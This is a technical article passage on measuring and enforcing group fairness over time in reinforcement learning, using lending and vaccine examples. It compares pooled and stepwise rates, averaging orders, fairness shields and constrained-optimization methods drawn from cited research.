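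Another way to get a guarantee is to keep each group's rate inside a fixed band in every period. If both groups' rates always lie between 45% and 50%, their pooled rates do too, so the pooled gap cannot exceed 5 points however the pools change. This is difficult with small pools, since a group with two applicants can only have a rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. For a band 5 points wide, Cano and colleagues require at least 20 applicants from each group in every period.

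They also tested how often the problem arises, using data on income, criminal risk, credit and bank marketing. One shield enforced demographic parity separately in ten periods of 50 decisions each. No run had equal numbers from the two groups in every period, but the gap in the running totals stayed within the limit in about 96% of runs. Extreme cases like the red and blue one therefore seem rare when the applicant population doesn't change, as these tests assumed. They may be more common in lending, where approvals and refusals change who applies and with what credit score.

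### What pooling can hide

A pooled rate ignores the order of events. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) compare two plans for sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to countries A and B. Under the first, A receives 20,000 doses a month for two months, then B receives 20,000 a month for the next two. Under the second, each country receives 10,000 doses a month for four months. Each country receives 40,000 doses under both plans, so the totals give no reason to prefer the second, even though under the first A has its full supply before B receives any.

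Pooling can also encourage a second period of unequal treatment to make up for the first. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on fairness shields, describes a program that accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B in its first 1,000 decisions. A shield that checks running totals would allow it to accept 50% of A and 72% of B in the next 1,000. If B has the same number of applicants in both periods, its pooled rate is 53.5%, only 3.5 points above A's, although the gap was 15 points in A's favor in the first period and 22 points in B's favor in the second.

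The members of B who were refused in the first period gain nothing from the second unless they apply again. Pooling gives every application equal weight, as Xu and colleagues want, but it lets one person's approval offset another's refusal. Fairness criteria for a single batch of decisions also allow this, but it is harder to accept over a long episode, because an early applicant may have lost a house or a college place by the time someone else benefits. Stepwise measures do not solve this problem either, since the sum of absolute gaps would count both periods, for a total of 37 points, without compensating anyone.

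### Periodic checks and fading memory

Between a single comparison at the end and a separate comparison at every step, there are several intermediate options. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four schedules for assessing what each party has received so far:

- *long-term* fairness, assessed only at the end;
- *periodic* fairness, assessed at regular intervals;
- *anytime* fairness, assessed after every step;
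- *bounded* fairness, assessed whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

The designer must then combine the assessments. Under the first vaccine plan, A's lead over B at the end of each month is 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 0 doses. The final lead is 0, the average is 20,000 and the largest is 40,000. Under the second plan, all three are 0. Limiting the largest lead protects a group from a long wait, even when later deliveries would close the gap.

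A periodic check on approval rates can use the totals since the start or only those from the latest period, and a designer can impose both checks. Totals since the start become less sensitive to each new period as they grow. If all periods have the same number of applicants, a gap of 50 percentage points in the tenth period, after nine periods of equal treatment, moves the overall gap by only 5 points. A check on the latest period alone would catch that gap but miss a small disadvantage that persists across periods.

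Any rule based on running totals requires a policy with memory. Two banks with identical applicants today may need to decide differently if one has refused many more red applicants in the past. The state therefore has to include the totals so far and, for a periodic rule, the number of steps until the next check. Alamdari and colleagues tried several kinds of memory in a 40-step lending simulation, where the fairness score depended on the difference between the numbers of loans made to the two groups so far. All the programs reached the required profit of 10%, but their fairness scores differed. The best one trained on each experience several times, as if it had occurred after different lending histories. The score compares numbers of loans, so a program with a perfect score would give a group with twice as many applicants no more loans than the other.

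Running totals keep growing, which makes learning harder in long episodes. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades. They multiply the old total by a factor $\gamma_p$ between 0 and 1 before adding each new amount. In one version they also divide by a count of time steps that fades in the same way. Replacing that count with applications gives a fading approval rate:

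$$\tilde{q}_{g,t} = \frac{\sum_{k \le t} \gamma_p^{\,t-k} N_{g,k}}{\sum_{k \le t} \gamma_p^{\,t-k} D_{g,k}}$$

At $\gamma_p = 0$ this is the stepwise rate, and at $\gamma_p = 1$ it is the pooled rate to date. The formula gives the most weight to the latest applicants, unlike ordinary discounting, which favors the earliest. In the red and blue example with $\gamma_p = 0.5$, the 100 early refusals count half as much at the second step, so red's rate is 1/51, or about 2%. If no more red applicants come, the rate stays at 2%, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. Old refusals lose influence only when more members of the group apply, so a group that the bank has driven away keeps its low rate.

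Kumar and Yeoh prove that fading totals stay within a fixed limit however long the episode lasts. With at most 100 applications per step and $\gamma_p = 0.9$, the fading total never exceeds 1,000, whereas the full total can reach 40,000 after 400 steps. In their experiments, programs that used fading totals learned fair policies, while those that used full totals failed as the episodes grew longer.

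They also argue that a perfect memory can overcompensate. If Alice is the only participant for ten steps and Bob then joins, equalizing their totals means giving everything to Bob until he catches up. An approval rate avoids this problem because Bob made no applications before he arrived. Equalizing approval rates can still require the bank to spend a long period favoring a group it refused in the past, and fading the memory shortens that period.

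Kumar and Yeoh support fading with psychological research showing that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. That research describes how people judge fairness, so it is weak evidence about how much an institution should be allowed to discount its past decisions. If applications arrive steadily and $\gamma_p = 0.9$, a refusal 44 steps ago has about 1% of the weight of one today, so a bank could meet the requirement by waiting, without making up for its earlier refusals.

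## The ratio of averages and the average of ratios

A pooled rate describes one episode. To judge a policy, a designer has to average over all the episodes it could produce, and the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Xu and colleagues average first. ELBERT's rate for group $g$ is the expected total of approvals divided by the expected total of applications:

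$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t N_{g,t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t D_{g,t}\right]}$$

Lazri and colleagues divide first. In MAFE each episode has its own rate, and the average runs over those rates:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\sum_t N_{g,t}}{\sum_t D_{g,t}}\right]$$

The ratio of averages can differ greatly from the average of ratios. Suppose that in half of all episodes one person applies and the bank approves them, and in the other half 99 people apply and the bank refuses them all. The approval rates are 100% and 0%, so the average of ratios is 0.5. Episodes have an average of 0.5 approvals and 50 applications, so the ratio of averages is 0.5/50, or 0.01.

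ELBERT's rate gives every applicant the same weight, so the busy episodes dominate. MAFE's gives every episode the same weight, so the lone applicant counts as much as the other 99 together. If $q$ is the rate in an episode, and $N$ and $D$ are its total approvals and applications, the exact relation is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{\mathbb{E}[D]} = \mathbb{E}[q] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q, D)}{\mathbb{E}[D]}$$

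The covariance is negative when episodes with many applications tend to have low rates, as in the example, and positive when they tend to have high ones. If every episode has the same number of applications, the covariance is zero and the two measures are equal.

In lending, the difference can be large because an episode stops early if the bank goes bankrupt. Suppose 10 people apply at every step. In half of the episodes, the bank approves 90% of them and goes bankrupt after 40 steps. In the other half, it approves 50% and survives for 400 steps. The average of the ratios is 70%, but the ratio of averages is 54% because the episodes that end in bankruptcy contain one eleventh of the applications.

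### Gaps that cancel between episodes

For the gap between two groups, it also matters when the designer takes the absolute value. ELBERT compares the groups after averaging, while MAFE compares them within each episode and averages the gaps:

$$\left|\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_0]}{\mathbb{E}[D_0]} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{\mathbb{E}[D_1]}\right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{N_0}{D_0} - \frac{N_1}{D_1}\right|\,\right]$$

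Suppose both groups have 100 applicants in every episode, and the bank tosses a coin at the start of each episode. On heads it approves all of group 0 and none of group 1, and on tails it does the reverse. Each group's rate is 0.5 under either kind of averaging, so ELBERT's gap is 0. But in every episode one group has a rate of 1 and the other 0, so MAFE's expected gap is 1.

ELBERT's measure therefore counts a policy as perfectly fair even though it shuts out a whole group in every run. MAFE's measure, the expected gap, instead fails to distinguish a fair lottery from favoritism. Suppose the bank has one loan to give and one applicant from each group. The expected gap is 1 whether the bank tosses a coin or always lends to group 0, while ELBERT's gap is 0 for the coin toss and 1 for always lending to group 0.

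Neither measure is stricter than the other. If the two steps of the red and blue example are instead two equally likely episodes, the groups' approval rates are equal within each episode. MAFE's expected gap is then 0, while ELBERT's is 99/101. This is the previous section's problem of shifting pools, but between episodes instead of steps.

The expected gap also counts differences that arise by chance. If a bank approves each applicant with a probability of 50%, regardless of group, ELBERT's gap is 0. But the realized rates differ by 5.6 percentage points on average with 100 applicants per group, and by about 18 points with 10 per group. A limit of 5 points on MAFE's measure would rule out this policy in both cases, and the bank would have to deliberately balance its approvals between the groups to meet it.

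### Across many runs or in each run

The same choice arises throughout multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program receives several rewards at each step and a *utility function* $u$ combines them into one number. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, set out the two standard criteria. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the list of totals from one episode:

$$\text{scalarized expected return} = u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]), \qquad \text{expected scalarized return} = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

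If $u$ is a weighted sum, applying it before or after taking the expectation gives the same result. Ratios and absolute differences are not weighted sums, so the order matters for rates. ELBERT's gap applies $u$ to the expected returns (a scalarized expected return), while MAFE's applies $u$ to the returns and then takes the expectation (an expected scalarized return).

An example in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has the same structure as the coin toss. One policy has an expected total 1.5 times as high as another's on both objectives, yet its utility is zero in every episode. Which policy is better depends on how people will use it. According to *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024), the survey recommends the scalarized expected return when "the policy will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes."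 Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average speed and power use. A patient who will be treated only once cares about the outcome of that treatment, which calls for the expected scalarized return.

If a bank runs the same policy in a thousand similar branches and a regulator examines the combined figures, ELBERT's gap measures what the regulator wants to know. But if a town's only branch favors one group, an opposite bias at a branch elsewhere does little for the town's applicants. And if the bank runs the policy only once, for one year, ELBERT's gap averages over many possible years, only one of which occurs.

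Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose the expected scalarized return for this reason. They measure fairness by the geometric mean of the users' rewards, which is zero if any user gets nothing. In their example, one policy gives a reward of 1 to one of two users, chosen at random, and another gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The random policy scores slightly better if the geometric mean is taken over the users' expected rewards, but it scores zero if the mean is calculated for each episode, because one user always gets nothing.

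The choice matters less when an episode contains thousands of independent decisions, because each episode's totals are then close to their expected values. It matters most when one chance event, such as a recession or a coin toss at the start, affects the whole episode.

Mertens and colleagues add a third criterion, which applies the utility function at every step and then sums the results, as stepwise fairness measures do. They argue that a single problem can need all three criteria. A worker who handles toxic substances can be harmed by one large dose, by a month's total or by years of low exposure. Mertens and colleagues know of no method that optimizes for all of these together. A lender could also want to limit the gap in each month, over each year and across all its branches.

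### Why the average of ratios calls for memory

Suppose each group has one applicant at each of two steps, and the bank can make one loan per step. At the first step, a loan officer picks one of the two groups at random. At the second step, a program decides. If the program has a record of which group received the first loan, it gives the second to the other group, and both groups end with an approval rate of 1/2. If it has data only on the current applicants, then half of the time it will pick the group that already has a loan, whatever rule it uses. The gap between the two groups' rates is then 1 in half of the episodes and 0 in the rest, so the expected gap is 0.5.

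ELBERT's gap gives the program no reason to remember, since a coin toss at the second step already brings it to 0. This holds in general. Expected totals depend only on the policy's *occupancy measure*, which is how often, in expectation, the policy visits each pair of state and action. Take any policy with memory, and build one without memory that chooses each action in each state as often as the original does on average. Both have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected profit and the same ELBERT gap. (If episodes have a fixed length, the state has to include the time step.)

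In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) prove such a result for any objective that increases with the expected returns, and note that the best policy may have to choose actions at random. Mertens and colleagues, by contrast, write that the state must include the rewards received so far under both criteria. For the scalarized expected return, the state must include them only if the policy may not randomize, in which case the policy can use differences in past events as a substitute for random choice.

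For the average of ratios, a designer can extend the state with the running totals, as for periodic checks:

$$\tilde{s}_t = \Big(s_t,\ \sum_{k<t} N_{0,k},\ \sum_{k<t} D_{0,k},\ \sum_{k<t} N_{1,k},\ \sum_{k<t} D_{1,k}\Big)$$

The program then receives a fairness reward only at the end of the episode, equal to minus the final gap. Because the state includes the totals, this is an ordinary reward and standard methods apply. Without the totals, the Bellman equation fails. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that this is because a non-linear utility does not split into a part for the present and a part for the future. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can suffice only if the quantity it tracks takes finitely many values, as counts do in episodes of limited length.

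Tracking the totals makes the state space much larger. With two groups there are four totals, and if a program sorts each into 100 bins, every original state becomes 100 million states. Kumar and Yeoh prove that this number grows exponentially with the number of parties whose totals the program tracks. A neural network can take the totals as inputs instead of using a table, but it still has to learn how to act under many different histories.

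Fan and colleagues found a cheaper method, which they call Welfare Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future return from each action in each state. Theirs keeps a separate estimate for each user, together with the discounted rewards $\mathbf{r}_{\text{acc}}$ that the users have received so far. After $c$ steps it chooses the action that maximizes

$$W\big(\mathbf{r}_{\text{acc}} + \gamma^c\, \mathbf{Q}(s, a)\big)$$

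where $W$ is the measure of fairness. Users who have received little so far get priority. The same idea would work for approval rates: add the approvals so far to the approvals expected later, do the same for applications, and then divide.

The table stays small because it has no separate entries for different histories. The program estimates future rewards as if its later choices would ignore the past, so the estimates converge, but the resulting policy may not be the best one. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean in every problem, whereas the geometric mean of expected rewards can be maximized efficiently.

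Memory helped in the experiments. In one, a taxi driver had to serve several routes fairly. With the same table, the version that used past rewards achieved a higher geometric mean and a higher total than the version that ignored them. In a constructed problem with $n$ users, a policy without memory scores at most $1/n$, while one with memory scores 1.

### Estimating a rate from a few episodes

A training program doesn't know the expected totals, so it estimates them from simulated episodes. ELBERT's training method averages the supply and demand over a batch of episodes and then divides. Each average is correct in expectation, but their quotient is not. In the example with 1 approval from 1 application or 0 from 99, the true ratio of averages is 0.01, and the estimate has these expected values:

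| Episodes in the batch | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.014 |

The bias comes from batches that contain only the small episodes. With a single episode, the estimate is that episode's rate, so a program that estimates ELBERT's rate one episode at a time is in effect using MAFE's. For large batches, the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of episodes. The example is extreme, and when the number of applications varies little between episodes, even a small batch gives little bias.

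The average of ratios has no such bias, since each episode's rate is an unbiased estimate of the quantity the designer wants to measure, but it can still be very noisy. MAFE's training method scores each candidate policy on one episode and keeps the highest scorers, so it keeps some candidates by luck.

Small denominators make both estimates noisy. If a group has $D$ applicants and the bank approves each independently with probability $p$, the standard error of the group's rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/D}$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 2.5 percentage points for 400 applicants and 25 points for 4. Most of the noise in the gap between two groups' rates therefore comes from the smaller group.

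Noise also pushes the estimated gap upward, because an absolute difference can't be negative. The bank that approves each applicant with a probability of 50% has an average gap of 5.6 points in episodes with 100 applicants per group. That average is the quantity of interest for MAFE, but for ELBERT it is an error, which pooling the totals of 100 episodes reduces to about 0.6 points.

Xu and colleagues define their gap with expected totals, but their formulas for the experiments use the totals recorded in a run. If they computed the gap in each run and then averaged the gaps, the reported figures include some chance variation and are closer to MAFE's measure.

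### A bound on every run

A limit on the expected gap doesn't limit the gap in any particular episode. An expected gap of 5 percentage points could come from a gap of 50 points in a tenth of the episodes and none in the rest. The fairness shields of Cano and colleagues, which override another program's decisions when necessary, keep the gap within a limit in every run.

The basic shield works over a fixed number of decisions, such as 100. For each applicant it sees the group, the original program's decision and the cost of reversing that decision. It must keep the final gap within a limit $\kappa$, and among all the ways of doing so it minimizes the expected cost of its interventions. Let $v(n)$ be the lowest expected cost from now on, given the counts $n$ of applicants and approvals in each group so far. At the end, $v(n)$ is 0 if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. Before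 that,

$$v(n) = \sum_x \Pr(x)\,\min\big\{v(n_{\text{keep}}),\ \ c_x + v(n_{\text{reverse}})\big\}$$

where $x$ is a possible next applicant with the program's decision, $c_x$ is the cost of reversing it, and the subscripts mark the counts that follow from each choice. The shield computes this table backward from the last decision. Because one infinite term makes the whole sum infinite, it avoids any position from which bad luck could make the limit unreachable.

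Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points and one decision remains. The bank has approved 25 of 49 applicants from group A and 20 of 50 from group B, a gap of 11 points. If the last applicant is from B, the shield must approve them, which gives 25/49 against 21/51, a gap of 9.8 points. If the applicant is from A, the shield must refuse them, which gives 25/50 against 20/50, a gap of exactly 10 points. If the bank had instead approved 26 applicants from A and the last applicant were from B, neither decision would meet the limit. The shield would have prevented this at an earlier decision.

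The table needs only the counts because the order of past decisions doesn't affect the final gap. This adds the same running totals to the state, and here the computation is practical, taking about a second for demographic parity over 100 decisions.

Cano and colleagues tested five kinds of classifiers, four of them trained with fairness methods. Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the fairness limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, but they never exceeded it with a shield. Chance explains part of these violations because the runs were short, at 100 and 75 decisions. For example, if a bank approves half of all applicants at random, the approval rates of two groups of 50 will differ by about 8 percentage points on average.

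The guarantee can greatly reduce accuracy. With a limit of 10 points, the average loss of accuracy was below 9% in every test of demographic parity, but for equal opportunity it ranged from about 2% to about 60%, depending on the data. One likely reason is that the shield has to account for every possible sequence of applicants, however improbable, and under equal opportunity, whether a person was qualified is known only after the decision.

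For repeated checks on the running totals, Cano and colleagues compute a new shield at the start of each period from the counts so far. This version met the limit in all test runs. Its formal guarantee holds only if both groups have enough applicants, because after an unequal start, a few new decisions may not bring the gap back within the limit.

Shields rely on the mix of applicants staying the same whatever the bank decides. A wrong estimate of that mix raises the cost of the interventions but doesn't weaken the basic shield's guarantee. But shields don't account for how a loan affects the borrower, so they may meet the limit by approving people who will default.

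## Limiting the gap between groups' rates

A fairness shield corrects decisions that another program has already made. A designer can instead build the limit into training, so that the program searches for the most profitable policy among those with a small enough gap. Xu and colleagues set this as the goal of ELBERT:

$$\max_\pi\ \eta(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_g q_g(\pi) - \min_g q_g(\pi) \le \delta$$

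Here $q_g(\pi)$ is group $g$'s rate under policy $\pi$, which is the group's expected numerator total divided by its expected denominator total. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the bank can use any policy that keeps all the groups' approval rates within 5 percentage points of one another.

### Measures of disparity

With two groups, the natural measure is the absolute difference between their rates. With more groups, the designer has to combine several rates into one number. Xu and colleagues subtract the lowest rate from the highest, while Lazri and colleagues take the standard deviation of the rates. Another option is to divide the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 1 when all rates are equal.

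| Groups' rates | Highest minus lowest | Standard deviation | Lowest divided by highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0 for one group, 0.6 for nine | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.72, 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

The first two rows differ only in their standard deviation, which is larger when every group is far from the average. Lazri and colleagues chose the standard deviation because the difference between the highest and lowest rates doesn't reflect the groups in between. But the standard deviation can be low even when one group is excluded. In the third row, one group has a rate of 0, yet the standard deviation is lower than in the first two. With 49 groups at 0.6 instead of nine, it would be only 0.08. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is 0.6 however many groups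 there are, so it is the better measure for a designer who wants to ensure that no group is excluded.

With two groups, the standard deviation is half the absolute difference between their rates. A limit of 0.05 on the standard deviation therefore allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points.

A limit on the quotient is strict when rates are low. Approval rates of 1% and 2% are only one point apart, but one group is twice as likely to be approved. The quotient also changes if the designer counts refusals instead of approvals. Approval rates of 72% and 90% have a quotient of 0.8, and the corresponding refusal rates of 28% and 10% have a quotient of 0.36, although the difference is 18 points in both cases.

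US federal guidelines on hiring, issued in 1978, use the quotient. Under their four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule may not last, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, presumably the 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the Civil Rights Act, which they interpret. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act's provisions on unintentional discrimination still protect workers, including from AI screening tools, although the Trump administration is attacking those provisions.

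MAFE allows several limits at once, one for each fairness measure, but the first version of the paper has a sign error in the constraint. Lazri and colleagues define each measure $F$ as *minus* the gap, so its best possible value is 0, and then require the expected value of $F$ to be at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, every policy passes, however unfair. If $B^{(m)}$ is the gap on measure $m$, written as a positive number, the intended constraint is

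$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[B^{(m)}\big] \le \epsilon^{(m)} \quad \text{for every measure } m$$

The version of their objective that uses penalties instead of limits has the correct sign.

### Constraints on totals

A constrained Markov decision process limits expected sums. Suppose every step has a cost $C(s_t, a_t)$, such as the bank's loss from a default. Write $\eta_C(\pi)$ for the expected return with this cost in place of the profit, and $L$ for the highest total allowed. The problem is

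$$\max_\pi\ \eta(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta_C(\pi) \le L$$

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the number of states is modest, linear programming solves this exactly. Instead of choosing a policy directly, the solver chooses its occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, with later visits discounted. The expected total cost is then a weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,C(s,a)$. The numbers $d(s,a)$ must also be consistent with the process, so the visits to each state have to equal its starting probability plus the discounted arrivals from other states:

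$$\sum_a d(s', a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s, a)\, d(s, a)$$

Here $\mu$ gives the starting probabilities and $T$ the transition probabilities. The designer recovers the policy by dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total number of visits to state $s$.

Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, use such a program to limit the differences between groups' *returns*. The constraint is $|J_i(\pi) - J_j(\pi)| \le \epsilon$ for every pair of groups, where $J_g(\pi)$ is the expected return of group $g$. These returns can use a different reward from the decision-maker's. In their lending example, the bank earns a profit while the applicant receives a reward of 1 for each loan. Groups can also respond differently to the same decision. In the same example, a refusal can lower an applicant's credit score only if the applicant is from the disadvantaged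 group.

The difference between two sums is also a sum, so this constraint is linear in the occupancy measure. In the lending example, it is equivalent to limiting the gap between approval rates, because every applicant applies at every step. When the number of applications varies, giving each group the same average number of loans per person no longer guarantees equal approval rates. For example, if people in group 0 apply four times on average and people in group 1 apply twice, an average of one loan per person in each group means approval rates of 25% and 50%.

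### Turning a rate constraint into constraints on totals

A minimum rate is easy to express as a constraint on a total. Write $\bar N_g(\pi)$ and $\bar D_g(\pi)$ for the expected totals of group $g$'s numerator and denominator rewards. As long as $\bar D_g$ is positive, multiplying both sides by it gives

$$\frac{\bar N_g(\pi)}{\bar D_g(\pi)} \ge c \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \bar N_g(\pi) - c\,\bar D_g(\pi) \ge 0$$

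The right-hand side is the expected total of a single reward, $N_{g,t} - c\,D_{g,t}$. For a minimum approval rate of 60%, each approval adds 0.4 and each refusal subtracts 0.6, and the expected total must not be negative. This is an ordinary constraint with its own Bellman equation. A maximum rate works the same way with the inequality reversed.

The same trick fails for the gap between two groups. Multiplying out $q_0 - q_1 \le \delta$ gives

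$$\bar N_0 \bar D_1 - \bar N_1 \bar D_0 \le \delta\, \bar D_0 \bar D_1$$

This contains products of totals, so it is not linear. No other rewriting as a set of linear constraints can work in general either. If two policies satisfy a linear constraint, so does a policy that picks one of them at random before each episode, but a random choice between two fair policies can be unfair. Suppose policy A approves 20% of applications from each group and policy B approves 80%, and that the two policies attract different applicants:

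| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 180/900 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Policy B | 80/100 = 80% | 720/900 = 80% |
| Coin toss between A and B | 130/500 = 26% | 370/500 = 74% |

Both policies have a gap of zero, and the coin toss has a gap of 48 percentage points.

There is a way around this. The gap is at most $\delta$ exactly when all the rates fit inside some band of width $\delta$, that is, when there is a number $c$ such that

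$$c \le q_g(\pi) \le c + \delta \quad \text{for every group } g$$

If the gap is within the limit, the lowest rate can serve as $c$. For a fixed $c$, the band is a minimum and a maximum rate for each group:

$$\bar N_g(\pi) - c\,\bar D_g(\pi) \ge 0, \qquad (c + \delta)\,\bar D_g(\pi) - \bar N_g(\pi) \ge 0$$

Both are linear in the occupancy measure, so the designer can solve one linear program for each of many values of $c$ and keep the most profitable solution. The search has to cover the whole range of $c$ because profit can have several peaks as $c$ changes.

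With $\delta = 0.05$ and steps of 0.01, $c$ runs from 0 to 0.95, which takes 96 linear programs. The resulting policy's gap never exceeds the 5-point limit. The policy also earns at least as much as the best policy with a gap of 4 points or less, because any such policy fits inside one of the 96 bands. The designer can also guarantee every group a minimum approval rate, for example 40% by starting the search at $c = 0.4$.

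The search is unnecessary if the policy cannot change the ratio of the groups' denominators. If group 0 always sends in $k$ times as many applications as group 1, then $q_0 - q_1 \le \delta$ becomes the linear constraint $\bar N_0 - k \bar N_1 \le \delta \bar D_0$.

A limit on the quotient can also be written as a band. The lowest rate is at least 80% of the highest when all rates lie between some $c$ and $c/0.8$. A limit on the standard deviation has no exact equivalent band, but the standard deviation is never more than half the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Keeping all rates within a band of width 0.1 therefore keeps the standard deviation at or below 0.05, though it excludes some policies that meet this limit.

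Multiplying out a positive denominator is a standard step in linear-fractional programming, the theory of optimizing ratios of linear functions. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, apply it to decisions about a single batch of people. They reduce a limit on the quotient of groups' rates to a family of problems, each with a fixed lower and upper bound on every group's rate, and prove that their method comes close to the best classifier. In a single batch, the approval rate is already linear because the classifier can't change who applies. They need the ratio form for rates such as the share of approved borrowers who default, whose denominator depends on the classifier's decisions. Over an episode, the approval rate's denominator also depends on past decisions, because they affect who applies.

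For any fixed $c$, ELBERT's problem is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, so existing methods for constrained reinforcement learning apply once the designer adds a search over the single number $c$. Xu and colleagues write that these methods cannot be applied directly to their problem, because the gap is not a cumulative sum and has no Bellman equation. This is true when the gap is treated as a single constraint.

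Solving 96 linear programs is practical for a small simulation, but training 96 neural networks may take too much compute. The same solver error also affects a small group's rate more than a large group's. If a solver lets the total $\bar N_g - c\,\bar D_g$ fall short by 2, a group with 1,000 expected applications misses its minimum rate by 0.2 percentage points, while a group with 10 misses it by 20.

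The derivation also relies on ELBERT's ratio of expected totals. Limiting MAFE's expected gap requires no search over $c$, because once the state includes the running totals, the limit is an ordinary constraint for any measure of disparity.

### Hard limits, adaptive multipliers and fixed penalties

A linear program treats the limit as a hard constraint, so its solution meets the limit exactly if the model of applicants is correct. Solving the program also shows when no policy can meet the limit. A bank that has to learn how applicants behave has a harder problem, because it may lend unfairly while learning.

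Satija and colleagues prove that a program can, with high probability, avoid exceeding the limit while it learns. It must start with a policy whose gap is known to be strictly below the limit. In their lending example, this policy approves everybody, which is fair but expensive. The program follows this policy until it has enough data, then considers only policies that stay within the limit even with a high estimate of one group's return and a low estimate of the other's. In simulated lending, this program had almost no violations. A program that used its best estimates without a safety margin lost less profit while learning but violated the limit many times. The guarantee covers expected returns, so the gap in a single episode can still exceed the limit. It also requires a small number of states.

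For larger problems, programs often use a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price on violations that changes during training. The program maximizes

$$\eta(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(b(\pi) - \delta\big)$$

where $b(\pi)$ is the gap and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the multiplier. After each round, $\lambda$ rises if the gap is above the limit and falls if it is below. The designer chooses $\delta$, and training looks for the price that enforces it.

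With a band, each minimum and maximum rate has its own multiplier, and once the multipliers are fixed, the program maximizes an ordinary sum of rewards. If a group's minimum approval rate is 60% and its multiplier is 50 dollars, the program adds 20 dollars to the bank's reward for each approval in that group and subtracts 30 dollars for each refusal.

The right multipliers exist if some policy lies strictly inside the band. At those multipliers, several policies may tie, and the best solution may be a random mixture of them. Training can therefore swing between policies that are too lax and ones that are too strict, even when their average meets the limit. A mixture of policies inside the band also stays inside it, because the constraints are linear. But if the program penalizes the gap itself, a mixture of fair policies can be unfair, as in the coin toss between policies A and B.

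Satija and colleagues compared a Lagrangian method with one that first computes an improved policy that approximately satisfies the constraint, then fits the neural network to that policy. The second method, which they call projection-based, has an approximate bound on the worst violation; they describe such a bound for Lagrangian methods as an open question. In simulations of walking robots with different bodies, both methods met the limit throughout training, and the projection-based one earned slightly higher returns. In a maze task, the gap was large at first because the initial random policy favored small robots over large ones, but both methods later brought it within the limit.

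Xu and colleagues use a penalty with a fixed weight $\alpha$ instead:

$$J(\pi) = \eta(\pi) - \alpha\, b(\pi)^2$$

With more than two groups, a smoothed version replaces $b$. The policy that maximizes $J$ has the highest return among all policies whose gap is no larger than its own, because any policy with a higher return and an equal or smaller gap would also have a higher $J$. A fixed penalty therefore solves the constrained problem for some limit on the gap, but the designer learns that limit only after training.

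The weight $\alpha$ also sets an upper limit on the gap. Suppose the most profitable policy earns 1,000 and the most profitable policy with no gap earns 900. The policy that maximizes $J$ must score at least 900, so its penalty is at most 100 and its gap is at most $\sqrt{100/\alpha}$. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points, the designer would need a weight of 40,000. The actual gap could be much smaller. If narrowing it by one point always costs 5 in profit, the policy that maximizes $J$ at this weight has a gap of about 0.6 points, so the bank gives up more profit than the 5-point limit requires.

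These statements apply to the policy that maximizes the objective $J$. Training a neural network on $J$ may produce a worse policy, so the designer still has to measure the gap after training.

### What the limits cost

A tighter limit can never raise the highest achievable return, because it only rules out policies. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* shows the usual pattern in a small simulated environment.

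In this 2025 paper, a learning program proposes policies and a simulated regulator checks whether each one gives every group a minimum average reward. Without the minimum, the best policy moves to a state belonging to group 2 and stays there. As the minimum rises, the total reward falls and the groups' rewards move closer together until they are equal.

A limit on the gap can also hurt the better-off group without helping the other. In Satija and colleagues' maze task, the programs delayed the small robots' learning until the large robots could reach the goal reliably. The researchers warn that their method can meet the limit by holding back the better-performing group. A minimum rate doesn't create this incentive, because lowering one group's rate doesn't help another reach the minimum.

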